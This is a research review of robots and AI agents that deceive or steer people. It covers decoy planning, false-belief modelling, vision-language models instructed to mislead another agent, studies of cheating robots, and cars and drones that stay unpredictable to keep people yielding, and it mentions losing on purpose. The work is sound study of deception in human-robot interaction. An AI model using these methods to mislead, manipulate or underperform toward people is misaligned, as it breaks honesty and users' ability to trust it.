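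Wagner and Arkin's robot needs a model of its target, whom they call the mark. The model contains features for recognising the mark, the actions the mark can take, and what the mark gains from each. Gray and Breazeal's robot does not model what its opponent wants, but its detailed geometric model lets it adapt to a new room without first running experiments there. Gray and Breazeal regard the two methods as complementary, since a robot could use known effects where it has them and run the slow simulation in other cases.

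Wagner and Arkin also give their robot a test for when to deceive. A situation warrants deception only if each side's result depends heavily on the other's choice and their interests agree little. Cooperative games fail this test, but it is met by games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and by the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. The hidden-object game would also pass, because the robot's result depends on which object the person plays and only one player can win.

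They tried the test on 1,000 random payoff tables, of which 19.1% warranted deception. Agents that deceived in those cases earned significantly more on average than agents that never did, even when the deception worked only 80% of the time. However, these were purely numerical simulations, in which a successful deception meant that the mark acted on the false table. The results suggest how much a successful deception is worth, but they don't show how often a real seeker would follow the tracks.

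They also leave out what happens once the seeker learns the tracks are false. With no tracks, a seeker has a one-in-three chance of choosing the right corridor. A seeker who knows the tracks always lead to a wrong corridor can rule that corridor out, which raises the chance to one in two. The robot would then be better off leaving no tracks. But the robot's model of the seeker does not include what the seeker thinks of the robot, and the learning method it builds on had produced accurate models only of partners who did not change.

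### Tracking beliefs with logic

Dissing and Bolander wanted a robot that could follow beliefs about beliefs to any depth. They used Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, with two external cameras. People stood behind a table, moved coloured cubes in and out of lidded boxes, and entered or left the room. The robot tracked who had seen what and answered questions such as "Where does A believe that B believes the red cube is?"

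It does this with dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system for describing how events change beliefs. The robot represents a situation as a set of possible worlds. From each world, arrows lead to the worlds that a given agent considers possible there. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world that their arrows reach:

B<sub>A</sub> φ is true in world *w* if φ is true in every world *v* to which an arrow of A's leads from *w*.

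When somebody acts, the robot makes two copies of the set of worlds and changes only one to reflect the action. Arrows for anyone who saw the action stay within the changed copy, while everyone else's lead from the changed copy to the unchanged one. In the Sally-Anne story, Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box while Sally is out. Anne's arrow stays in the actual world, where the marble is now in the box. Sally's arrow leads to a world where the marble is still in the basket and Anne believes it is there. The robot can therefore infer that Sally is wrong about both the marble's location and Anne's belief.

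The robot finds a higher-order belief by following one agent's arrows and then another's. This method needs no fixed limit on the number of levels, whereas Gray and Breazeal's robot needs another layer of copies for each level.

Dissing and Bolander tested the robot on first-order beliefs in 25 trials with 50 people who did not know it. The robot identified the false belief correctly every time. In most trials, though, people had to repeat at least one action that the robot had missed, usually because they had moved a cube so fast that the camera image blurred. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the reasoning works, but not that the whole system does. An opponent in a competitive game would be unlikely to repeat a move so that the robot could see it.

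Dissing and Bolander also designed a second-order task on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot. The red cube starts in box 1. A leaves the room, and B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves too. C puts it back in box 1. A then returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again. A and B now both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, but each wrongly thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot passed without any special programming. As far as Dissing and Bolander knew, no robot had passed a higher-order false-belief task before.

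The robot checks for false beliefs in order to help people. When someone says they have come to pick up a particular cube, the robot tells them where it is only if they are wrong about its location. A competing robot could use the same check to decide when to keep quiet.

But Dissing and Bolander say that standard models in this logic cannot represent someone recovering from a false belief, and that doing so requires models that also rank worlds by plausibility. Their second-order task avoids the problem because C puts the cube back before A returns, so A finds it where A expects. A player who sees the cylinder behind the robot's back would need to recover from a false belief, and the robot most needs to know what the player thinks after that happens.

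### Checking the model against what the person does

Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe several earlier systems, including Gray and Breazeal's, as "open-loop". These systems start with an assumption about what the person believes and update it according to what the person can see the robot doing, but they never correct it using the person's behavior. They therefore rely on correct assumptions about what the person has observed and what the person initially thought of the robot. Dissing and Bolander's robot is open-loop in much the same way, since it infers people's beliefs from what they could see.

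In the hidden-object game, the robot's assumption about what the person believes at the start is more doubtful than its assumption about what the person sees, because the robot can calculate what is in the person's line of sight but not whether the person arrived expecting tricks.

Brooks and Szafir propose inferring a person's view of the robot from that person's actions. In their example, people want to walk past a robotic arm that is putting objects into a box. Someone who is sure the arm will stay near the box may pass close to it, while someone who thinks it could swing out will keep their distance.

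The method uses a simplified form of the interactive POMDP from the last section. Let *m* be a possible view of the robot, such as "it will stay still", and let Q(*s*, *m*, *a*) be the total reward that a person with that view can expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*. The method assumes that people usually choose actions with a high expected reward, but not always:

P(*a* | *s*, *m*) ∝ e<sup>Q(*s*, *m*, *a*)</sup>.

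The robot multiplies these probabilities over all the actions it has observed and uses Bayes' rule to find out which view best explains them.

To apply a similar calculation to the hidden-object game, suppose the robot considers its opponent equally likely to be trusting or suspicious. A trusting player plays the object they see 90% of the time, and a suspicious one 20% of the time. The opponent therefore has a 55% chance of playing the object they see, so the robot does slightly better with the decoy. If the opponent plays the other object, the probability that they are suspicious rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. The chance that they will play what they see next time falls to about 28%, so the robot should now carry its object openly. An open-loop robot would not update its estimate after the first game.

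### The online study

Brooks and Szafir tested their method in an online game with 102 people. Each participant moved a character across a grid to a goal, taking turns with a virtual robot that they had to avoid. In each set of five trials, the robot either stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place or chased the participant. Participants learned which it would do before the set began, practised once and answered a question to show they had understood. The researchers therefore knew what each person believed about the robot and could check whether the method recovered this from the person's moves.

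The researchers used data from ten participants to set the method's parameters and tested it on the other 92. It picked the right type of robot 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the right type was among its top two choices 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the mistakes confused the robot that stood still with the one heading for a fixed place, or the random robot with the chasing one. The first two are safe to pass closely and the other two are not, so people's movements seem to have shown whether they thought the robot was dangerous more clearly than what they expected it to do.

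Brooks and Szafir also expected that taking people's views of the robot into account would make it easier to work out which goal those people were heading for, but the data did not support this. A simpler method that treated the robot as a stationary obstacle did about as well.

The study shows that a person's actions can carry information about their view of a robot, but under favourable conditions, with only four possible views and participants whose views were accurate. The method assumes that a person's view stays the same during the encounter, so by itself it would not detect when someone becomes suspicious. Brooks and Szafir suggest combining it with open-loop modelling, so that a robot first predicts how its behaviour will change the person's view and then corrects the prediction when the person acts.

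Feedback would do little for a robot that plays the hidden-object game only once, because the clearest sign of what the person believes is their choice of object, which comes at the end of the game. Feedback is more useful over repeated encounters, as in controllers that track what a driver expects of an autonomous car.

### Vision-language models in a game of misleading cues

The robots described so far have a built-in, explicit representation of other agents. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, have no separate part for this. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, August 2026) tested whether such models can still use their movements to guide or mislead another agent.

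The test takes place in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. A character called Marie knows which one. The other character, the participant, has to find out by watching and questioning her. They take turns for ten rounds, moving, turning and changing their facial expressions, and they also speak in rounds 3, 6 and 9. At the end, the box closer to the participant opens. In the cooperative mode Marie should help the participant find the reward, and in the competitive mode she gains if the participant gets the wrong box.

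Yan and colleagues also varied the order of theory of mind in Marie's instructions. At order zero, she should not consider what the participant will infer, so in the competitive mode she should go towards the reward and reveal its location, like the robot that carries its cylinder in the open. At order one, she should work out how the participant will interpret her behaviour and send misleading cues.

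They ran 50 trials in each of the four conditions for eleven vision-language models, one text-only model and PCM-LLM, a system that combines a language model with an explicit theory-of-mind component. Both characters were artificial. The main score is the share of trials with the outcome the instructions imply. When Marie is supposed to deceive, a trial counts toward the score if the participant chooses the wrong box. A participant who ignores her and picks at random will do this half the time.

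PCM-LLM scored 70% when it had to deceive and 92% in the other competitive condition. None of the vision-language models scored significantly above 50% in either condition. Some scored far below 50% because their characters often failed to get closer to one box than to the other. Changing the order of theory of mind in the instructions did not reliably change the models' behaviour in the expected direction.

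Yan and colleagues found that most models did not give clear cues with their movements and gaze, and that when Marie did give clear cues, the participant did not follow them. One of the larger models, with 14 billion parameters, consistently moved and looked towards the reward in the cooperative mode, but the participant's choices were almost unrelated to these cues.

They then trained two of the models to imitate PCM-LLM's actions. The smaller model's deception score rose from about 40% to 70%, but this result did not differ significantly from chance. The participant still tended to go against Marie's cues in every condition, even when the cues were supposed to help. Yan and colleagues conclude that the training made behaviour more variable but not more strategic.

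PCM-LLM's success is not clear evidence of deception by movement either. When Marie had to deceive, she still mostly looked towards the right box. In one successful trial, she approached the box with the reward while showing a negative expression and said that she preferred the other box. The participant's mistake could have come from her face, her words or both. PCM-LLM also comes from the same research group, which presents it as proof that the task is possible, not as a like-for-like competitor.

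Yan and colleagues tested only fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and no closed commercial ones, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems of 2026. They also had no human comparison group.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

A model's movements can contradict its words. In one cooperative trial, Marie correctly said which box held the reward, and the participant acknowledged this. But the participant's recorded preferences did not change, and its only step was towards the other box.

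In one competitive trial, Marie was supposed to deceive the participant but told the truth about the reward in all three conversations. The participant went to the wrong box anyway, so by the main score the trial counts as a successful deception, even though no deception took place. Marie may still have followed her instructions, since the wording in the prompt was only that she "may mislead" a participant she disliked.

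Other errors had more to do with confusing left and right than with reasoning about people's beliefs. In one case, the reasoning of the model playing Marie called for a slight move towards the light brown box as a hint. That box was on Marie's left, but the model selected a move forward and to the right, towards the dark box, which suggested the opposite of what the participant was meant to believe. Gray and Breazeal's method guards against this kind of mistake because it tries movements on a virtual robot first, so the wrong direction would show up before the real robot moved.

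## Experiments in single games: deception, cheating and suspicion

Gray and Breazeal's robot chooses a plan that produces the intended beliefs in its own model of the person. To test whether the plan also works on real people, the researchers ran an online study. Participants read the rules of the hidden-object game, watched a video of the robot taking its turn, and said which object they would play in reply. The researchers filmed from the opponent's side and programmed the robot to treat the camera as its opponent, so it hid from viewers whatever it would have hidden from a person.

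Of the 113 people who completed the questionnaire, 41 saw the decoy version, 37 saw the robot hide the cylinder without a decoy, and 35 saw it carry the cylinder in the open. After answering, the first two groups watched the same turn from a second angle, which showed what the robot had behind its back, and answered the same questions again.

| Group | Football | Cylinder | No preference | Robot's chance of winning |
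|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, first video | 31 | 7 | 3 | 79% |
| Hidden cylinder, first video | 11 | 14 | 12 | 46% |
| Open carrying | 3 | 31 | 1 | 10% |
| Decoy, after the reveal | 8 | 18 | 15 | 38% |
| Hidden cylinder, after the reveal | 1 | 32 | 4 | 8% |

We calculated the last column, since Gray and Breazeal report only the choices. We assumed that the robot plays the cylinder, as it did in every version, and that people with no preference are equally likely to choose either option.

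On these figures, the decoy turned a game the robot would nearly always lose into one it would win about four times in five. The three groups' first choices differed by far more than chance would explain. The simulations described earlier could not show how many people would trust the football on first seeing it. In this study 31 of 41 did, which gives a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 61% to 86%, so even the low end favours the decoy against newcomers.

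The hidden-cylinder group was close to the 50% that the theory predicts. The other two groups fit the theory slightly less well. Both saw a robot carrying a single object, so they should have trusted the display equally, but 79% of the decoy group and 90% of the open-carrying group played what they saw (again splitting the undecided evenly). The decoy robot kept an arm behind its back, which may have seemed odd to alert viewers. With groups this small, though, the difference may well be due to chance.

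People watching a recording are an easier test for the robot than opponents in a live game. The viewers had nothing at stake and could not lean sideways for a better view. A camera also stays pointed at the scene, so the study shows that the robot can block a line of sight but not that it can cope with a distracted opponent.

The study also can't show whether modelling nested beliefs helped, since none of the robot's mental-state goals required it. Scripting the robot's movements would have produced the same videos and presumably the same choices. To isolate the value of second-order awareness, an experimenter would need to test two robots against both trusting and suspicious opponents. One robot would track only what people have seen, and the other would also track their suspicions.

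### When the hidden hand comes into view

In the second video, the hidden-cylinder group saw the robot holding one object, and 32 of the 37 viewers chose to match it. The decoy group now saw the robot with an object in each hand. Only 18 of these 41 viewers chose the cylinder, while eight chose the football and 15 had no preference. By the same calculation as before, the robot would still win 38% of these games, nearly four times as many as with open carrying, even though its trick was visible.

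People who chose the cylinder reasoned from the robot's motive. The robot could have played either object, but it had made an effort to hide one of them. Eleven of the 18 explained their choice this way in written comments, saying for example that the robot was "hiding" the cylinder from them.

Gray and Breazeal also informally reviewed the comments of the 15 undecided people. Six described what the robot was doing without mentioning a motive, and without a motive, a robot holding two objects gives no clue about which one it will play. Six more seemed confused by the task or had missed part of the video, and some apparently had not noticed the cylinder. The other three, mentioned earlier, imagined further trickery.

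These answers are a small example of the second-order awareness problem. Before the reveal, 62 of the 76 people who saw the robot carrying a single object chose that object. After the reveal, everyone in the decoy group had seen the same two objects, but their choices split three ways. The robot's model would assign them all the same belief, that the robot was carrying a football and a cylinder.

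These differences would matter if a robot played the same people again. Someone who saw no motive behind the hidden hand might fall for the decoy a second time. Someone who thought "it was hiding the cylinder, so it will play the cylinder" might now distrust whatever the robot displayed, and the three who expected further trickery might guess.

But that is conjecture, because nobody played again. The second video showed the same turn from another angle, so it tested how people interpret a trick once they know about it, not whether they would trust the robot next time. Three people out of 41 are also too few to show how common this deeper suspicion is.

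### What people expect of a machine opponent

The decoy's success against newcomers makes sense if most people do not expect a robot to reason about their thoughts. Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, tested this expectation online with 155 people. Participants watched a video in which a humanoid robot kept track of a ball under one of two cups while a person deliberately distracted it and moved the ball twice. Only 19% predicted that the robot could locate the ball. Thellman and colleagues take this prediction as a sign that a participant implicitly credited the robot with second-order reasoning, such as a belief about what the person was trying to do.

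The 19% figure may overstate how many participants expected the robot to see through a trick. With only two cups, some might have expected it to find the ball by luck, or imagined that it had better sensors than a person. Even if the figure is right, about four in five participants did not expect the robot to see through a trick, and such people are unlikely to suspect it of planning one.

A person who has just been tricked has more reason to be suspicious, but may still think of the robot as a machine that follows rules. Terada and Yamada (2017), in *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, distinguish two ways of predicting an opponent. In mind-reading, you assume that something inside the opponent, such as an intention, produces its behaviour. In behaviour-reading, you look for rules that connect situations to actions, without assuming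 anything about what lies behind them. A behaviour-reader who finds a rule can exploit it, but an opponent with a mind may notice and change the rule, so it is safer to play unpredictably against such an opponent.

Terada and Yamada had 85 Japanese students play penny-matching, which has the same payoffs as the hidden-object game. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Each student saw a video of one of four opponents: a man, a small humanoid robot called NAO, a bear-like robot or a laptop. The students believed they were playing this opponent online, but the same program chose the opponent's moves in every case.

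The students played 15 games of six rounds, with the sixth round worth 20 times as much as the others. In the first three games, the program followed a simple pattern throughout, such as all heads or alternating heads and tails. From the fourth game on, it followed a pattern for five rounds and broke it in the sixth. The first five rounds suggested a move that the program would not make, just as the football in the robot's right hand had.

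Nearly everyone lost the big round of the fourth game. After that, students playing the robots or the laptop worked out the new rule and exploited it. Students playing the man won the sixth round significantly less often over the remaining 11 games, although the program was just as easy to beat. Terada and Yamada conclude that these students mixed their choices because they expected a human deceiver to change tactics again, while the others assumed the machine had merely switched from one fixed rule to another.

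The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. Terada and Yamada measured how often students won, not how random their choices were, and students who were slower to understand the man would have produced the same result. Purely random play would have won half the time, but the winning rate against him stayed above that, so at least some students must have been exploiting the pattern.

If the explanation is right, people become predictable again after a machine has fooled them once, because they expect the same trick and play against it. In terms of the earlier calculation, *q*, the chance that they play the object they see, drops from well above one half to well below it. A robot programmed to exploit this could carry its real object openly in the second game and win. Terada and Yamada's program never changed its rule a second time, so their experiment does not show how people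 would react if it did.

Appearance may matter too. Terada and Yamada first had 25 other students rate the four opponents. The students considered the man more intelligent, more unpredictable and more likely to have a mind than any of the machines. But Terada and Yamada also cite an experiment by Takahashi and colleagues in which people responded to a sophisticated android much as they did to a human. Expectations of machines have probably changed since 2017, now that many people have used chatbots whose answers are hard to predict.

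### How deeply people reason when they know what they face

In *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge studied how people play when they know that a machine is reasoning about them. They had 16 students play against software whose depth of reasoning was known exactly. The students played the Mod game, which is similar to rock-paper-scissors but has more options. Two players each choose one of 24 numbers arranged in a circle, and a player scores a point by choosing the number just above the opponent's, so 5 beats 4 and 1 beats 24. In most rounds nobody scores, and a player choosing at random would score less than once in 20 rounds.

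The opponents were based on de Weerd's simulated players. Three used first-, second- and third-order theory of mind, and the fourth picked one of these levels at random each round. The students played 20 rounds against each opponent and then faced all four again. The screen showed which order of reasoning they were facing, except against the fourth.

Once you see how a first-order opponent works, you can beat it every time by adding two to your last number. Suppose it chose 23 last time and you won with 24. It predicts that you expect it to repeat 23 and will therefore repeat 24, so it plays 1, and you win with 2. By the same reasoning it plays 3 in the next round, and you win with 4. Against this opponent, each of the 16 students added two more often than they made any other move.

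Opponents that reasoned more deeply were much harder to beat. Veltman and colleagues compared the students' moves with eight possible strategies and estimated how common each was in the population the students came from. Five of the strategies were based on orders of theory of mind, including order zero, and three on simple habits.

| Opponent | Students' median score out of 20 | Average time per move | Strategies that fitted best |
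|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 16 | 3.7 seconds | second-order (26%), first-order (22%) |
| Second-order | 5 | 5.7 seconds | first-, second- and third-order |
| Third-order | 3 | 6.7 seconds | third-order (23%), fourth-order (21%) |
| Switching at random | 1 | 4.8 seconds | reacting to the opponent's last number; repeating winning moves and changing losing ones |

The students therefore seem to have reasoned more deeply when their opponent did, and those classed as deeper reasoners tended to score higher. Veltman and colleagues had not expected to find fourth-order reasoning, because people in earlier experiments with strategic games had usually used low orders of reasoning and adapted slowly.

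The highest estimates may overstate how deeply people reasoned. Veltman and colleagues point out that placing the numbers in a circle encourages people to think in steps, such as "two further on", whereas their models assume that people think in particular numbers. As a result, a player who predicts an opponent's next step without any theory of mind can look like a first-order player who predicts the next number.

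There is a similar problem with rejecting the habit of adding two as an explanation. The model of that habit treated all other numbers as equally likely, but students who departed from the pattern still tended to choose nearby numbers. A looser model, in which people usually add two and otherwise add something close to two, might have fitted better.

The Mod game also makes an opponent's reasoning unusually easy to infer, because a single move among 24 options can reveal a strategy. When there are only two options, most strategies will often lead to the same move. In earlier matching pennies experiments, people relied mostly on simple habits, but they also had only 1.3 seconds to choose. The hidden-object game has two options but plenty of time, so it is unclear which result applies to it.

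The students also differed from Gray and Breazeal's viewers in that they had read about orders of theory of mind and knew how their opponents reasoned. The experiment shows that people can think several steps ahead against a machine when someone has told them that it does the same, but it provides little evidence of what they do unprompted. This suggests that a reputation for clever reasoning is a handicap for a robot that depends on a decoy, because it prompts opponents to look for the trick before they have lost to it.

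### Does deception make a robot seem to have a mind?

Gray and Breazeal expected people to credit the robot with more of a mind once they learned about the hidden cylinder. Before and after the reveal, the decoy group rated how much they agreed with four statements about the robot's performance and inner workings, using a five-point scale. All four ratings changed significantly in the expected direction.

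Cheating has a similar effect. In 2010, Short, Hart and two colleagues at Yale had people play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot modelled on an infant. Nico played fairly with one group. With a second, it falsely claimed to have won three rounds that it had lost or tied. With a third, it made the same false claim in three rounds and also changed its hand to the winning shape.

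Hart summarises the results in a set of lecture slides, *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. People who played the fair robot were bored. Those who heard only the false announcement thought the robot was malfunctioning. Those who saw it change its hand thought it was cheating, became more engaged and attributed more agency to it. The false announcement could have been a counting error, but changing its hand after seeing the player's looks like a deliberate attempt to win.

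Nico's cheating did not deceive anyone, however, because the player could see the hand change. Gray and Breazeal's decoy may have made their robot seem more minded because it showed that the robot could reason about what people see, or merely because it showed that the robot was trying to win. The Yale result suggests that showing an intent to win would be enough. Nico was also not autonomous, since a researcher operated it by remote control.

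*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* describes a later experiment that helps show whether people react to cheating in particular or to bad behaviour in general. Its team included Brian Scassellati, one of the original researchers. Eighty people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or, in the control group, only stretched its hand. All three kinds of bad behaviour produced strong emotional reactions, but only cheating made people talk to the robot more. Perhaps this is because cheating, unlike an insult, changes the result of the game and gives the player something to dispute.

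Ullman, Leite and colleagues compared a cheating robot with a cheating person in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (2014). They showed people videos of a modified game of Battleship, in which players call out shots at ships they cannot see. Kevin, who was either a man or a NAO robot, played against a man named David. Each participant saw one honest game and one in which Kevin moved a ship out of the line of fire and declared a miss. Unlike Nico's cheating, this counts as deception, because Kevin benefits from David's false belief that his shot missed.

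Ullman and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 179 (87 who saw the man and 92 who saw the robot). Participants rated Kevin on seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Honest man | Cheating man | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

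Cheating made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the man slightly less so. It made both seem to act more intentionally, though the increase was about half as large for the robot. These changes are small on a seven-point scale, but they are in the same direction as those in the other studies.

Participants also rated the robot as more intelligent than the man overall. Ullman and colleagues suggest that people judged each player against others of its kind, so Kevin the robot seemed clever for a robot. Participants in the hidden-object game may have judged their robot the same way. Before the reveal, most of the decoy group thought the robot had carelessly given away its move, and Gray and Breazeal acknowledge that such low expectations may have amplified the effect of discovering the trick. A high rating for a deceptive robot may therefore reflect surprise as much as a considered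 belief that it has a mind.

It is also unclear how well these ratings predict the way people will play. After their first video, some participants in Thellman and colleagues' study saw the robot find the ball despite the distraction. This changed what they said about its ability to reason about others, but not how they later played against a virtual version of it. Participants who had predicted from the start that it would find the ball did play differently, but their answers to direct questions about its reasoning were no different from other people's. So people in the decoy group who said that the robot had more going on inside it may not have been ready to treat it as a more cunning opponent.

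This is a reason for a robot that tracks suspicion to rely more on what people do than on what they say. Brooks and Szafir's method infers a person's view of a robot from the person's movements, which gives it an advantage over any questionnaire.

### Trust and the choice of a teammate

In most of the studies, trickery made a robot seem to have more of a mind, but the results differ on whether it made people want to interact with the robot. Gray and Breazeal asked participants whether they would rather have the robot on their own team or the opposing team in a future game.

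| Group | Wanted the robot on their team, first video | After the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 10 of 41 (24%) | 26 of 41 (63%) |
| Hidden cylinder | 21 of 37 (57%) | 23 of 37 (62%) |
| Open carrying | 9 of 35 (26%) | not asked again |

Learning that the robot had fooled them made people in the decoy group much keener to team up with it. The hidden-cylinder group barely changed their answers, which suggests that the increase did not come merely from watching a second video or answering the same question twice. Gray and Breazeal conclude that the robot's ability to manipulate mental states made people more willing to work with it.

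The figures support a narrower conclusion, that people seem to have wanted a teammate that could hide its move, whether or not it also used a decoy. Before the reveal, the decoy robot was about as popular as the one that carried its cylinder openly, presumably because both seemed to be giving their move away. After the reveal, it was about as popular as the robot that had only hidden the cylinder, so planting a false belief added no visible appeal beyond that of concealment.

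People can want a skilled player on their side without trusting or approving of that player. A football fan may want a notorious diver on the team because he will fool the referee and not the fan. A robot teammate aims its tricks at somebody else, so people could choose it in the teaming question without relying on its honesty. The question also offered only two options, teammate or opponent, so choosing the robot as a teammate could just mean that people did not want to face it again.

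Ullman and colleagues did ask about trust, and found that cheating lowered the robot's average trustworthiness score from 5.63 to 2.36, nearly as large a drop as the man's. The score combined ratings for fairness, honesty and trustworthiness, so some drop was inevitable when Kevin had plainly been dishonest. Players in Short and colleagues' experiment also rated the game as less fair and honest when the robot cheated.

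This does not really contradict Gray and Breazeal's findings, because the robots did different things and the researchers asked different questions. Kevin broke an explicit rule of Battleship by moving a ship after the game had begun, whereas the rules of the hidden-object game let the robot carry both objects across the room. People may distrust a robot that cheats but admire one that bluffs within the rules, though neither study compared the two. Ullman and colleagues also did not ask whether participants wanted Kevin as a teammate. Their participants only watched the game, while most of Gray and Breazeal's decoy group had just fallen for the trick themselves.

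Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, measured admiration and trust in the same people. Their robot imitated the street vendors who offer a customer an ice cream and repeatedly snatch it away before handing it over. A robotic arm held out a fake cone on the end of a 55-centimetre rod. A sensor tracked the person's hand, and the arm dodged it with five tricks, such as twisting the cone to the far side of the rod or swinging it away in a large arc. Magnets held the cone to the rod and the rod to the arm, so both would come off safely if somebody bumped into them.

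Kim and colleagues analysed data from 90 of the 91 people they recruited. Each person received the cone once with the tricks and once without, in random order, and they were not warned that the robot might tease them. Participants rated the handover with tricks as far more deceptive. They also found it more enjoyable, challenging and engaging, and considered the robot slightly more competent. But they thought the robot was less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and they felt less safe and less competent themselves.

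Most of these differences were large. Kim and colleagues report them as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in the ratings that an effect accounts for once other effects are set aside, and count anything above 0.14 as large. The effect sizes were 0.45 for the improvement in pleasure, 0.42 for the improvement in engagement, and 0.50 for the declines in both reliability and perceived safety. The effect size for the gain in the robot's rated competence was only 0.06, and the gain was not significant within any of the three groups that saw shorter or longer versions of the routine.

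The same trick can therefore make people enjoy a robot more and trust it less. This partly reconciles the teaming results with the Battleship ratings, since a person may pick a robot for a game because it is fun and skilful but still doubt almost everything it signals.

It is less clear that deception caused the loss of trust. The tricky robot was also unreliable and waved a rod near people's hands, and either fact could have lowered its ratings for reliability and safety even if nobody had been misled. Kim and colleagues found that people who managed to take the cone felt no safer than those who did not, so failure alone does not explain the lower safety ratings. But the robot did not warn any group before it started dodging, so the study could not separate the effect of being misled from the effect of the movements. The robot also gained nothing at the person's expense, so its routine meets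 the error condition for deception used here but not the advantage condition.

Making the routine longer or shorter had no clear effect on the ratings. People who saw the longest version said they would pay an average of $9.87 for an ice cream served that way, compared with $4.59 for a plain handover, but the amounts varied widely and did not differ overall across the three groups. Each person saw the trick only once, and Kim and colleagues note that with repetition the novelty might wear off or trust might erode further.

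## Experiments over repeated encounters: steering what people expect of a robot

Most of the people in the last section met their robot only once. Someone who meets the same robot every day learns its habits, so a move that worked only because they didn't know those habits stops working.

Sagheb and colleagues measured this on a simulated road. They count a robot as influential if it changes what a person does and earns more reward as a result. Their autonomous car earned reward for slowing a human driver without a collision, so it would, for example, merge in front of people to make them brake.

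The car treated each encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other makes the best reply. It predicted how a sensible driver would reply to each action it could take, then chose the action whose predicted reply was best for the car. This method works well in single encounters, but the predicted reply never changes. If the car predicts that a driver will brake at the first merge, it predicts the same at the twelfth.

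Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone had 12 encounters on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. By the last encounter, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than they had at first, except at the roundabout, where few had yielded at first. The in-person drivers got further along the road than they had at first in all three settings. Sagheb and colleagues conclude that the online group had learned to ignore the car, while the drivers had learned to anticipate and avoid it.

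The drivers had practised until they reached expert scores, so better control of their own car probably doesn't explain the improvement. But they practised without an autonomous car on the road, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to another car of any kind. The study had no comparison car that drove without trying to influence people.

### Modelling how a person adapts

Sagheb and colleagues' unified framework gives the person two hidden properties. The first, *z*, is their current strategy, such as driving aggressively or defensively. The second, φ, is the rule by which they change strategy, such as "slow down if the car merges in front of me". If *s* is the physical situation and *a*<sub>R</sub> and *a*<sub>H</sub> are the robot's and the human's actions, then

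*a*<sub>H</sub> = π(*s*, *z*)

next *z* = *g*(*s*, *a*<sub>R</sub>, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *z*, φ)

next φ = *h*(*s*, *a*<sub>R</sub>, *a*<sub>H</sub>, φ).

Earlier methods leave out the third line. Some let a person's strategy change, but always by the same rule.

The hidden-object game shows why each line matters. Suppose a person plays the object they see until they lose, then plays the opposite until they lose again, and so on. A robot that always uses the decoy wins the first game and loses the rest. A robot that expects the person to repeat their latest strategy wins every other game. A robot that also knows the switching rule alternates between the decoy and open carrying, and wins every time. But a person who keeps losing will probably try something else, such as tossing a coin, and only a robot that models changes in φ could foresee this. Such a robot might even lose a game on purpose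 to delay the change.

The robot can see *s* but has to infer *z* and φ from what the person does. This makes the task a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), a POMDP in which part of the state is visible. Solving one exactly takes too much computation unless the problem is small, so Sagheb and colleagues used a program that approximates the solution by simulating many possible futures.

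In one test, a simulated driver became aggressive once the car had merged in front in more than three of the past six encounters, and defensive again after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the framework held the driver back more than the Stackelberg method did and caused fewer collisions. However, the robot was given these two kinds of driver in advance and only had to work out which one it was facing. Real people may adapt in ways that fit neither kind.

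### Staying hard to predict

If people work around a robot once they can predict it, the robot may keep its influence by staying hard to predict. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, proposed three ways to do this. The designer can add random noise to the robot's movements, reward it for producing situations that differ from earlier ones, or reward it for leaving the person unsure what it is trying to achieve. The third method adds a bonus to the robot's usual reward:

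total reward = task reward + λH(*b*).

Here *b* is what the person will believe about the robot's aims at the next encounter, and λ sets the size of the bonus. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the person is sure and highest when every possibility seems equally likely.

In one experiment, eleven people walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while a drone flew across their path. The drone was rewarded for speed, so it did better when people let it go first. Each person had 25 encounters with a Stackelberg drone, which always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance, and 25 with a drone that used the uncertainty bonus. The bonus made the drone switch at random between backing off early and holding its course until the person was close.

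The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time in reverse, which Sagheb and colleagues take as a sign that people yielded to it more. But a drone that sometimes waits longer before backing off will reverse less on those occasions even if people treat it no differently. The Stackelberg drone reversed more in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not firmly show that this drone lost influence.

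A second study tested the full framework. Twenty people drove in a simulator and encountered each of three cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the Stackelberg method, one added random noise to it, and one planned with the framework. All three slowed people down at first, but only the framework car kept doing so. In both settings, drivers made less progress against it than against either of the others. It also had fewer collisions at the intersection, though on the highway it had about as many as the car with added noise.

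The drivers found the framework car the hardest to predict and said they had to adjust to it the most. Noise alone did not have this effect, perhaps because it obscures a car's exact path but not whether the car is about to cut in, which a driver trying to get past needs to know.

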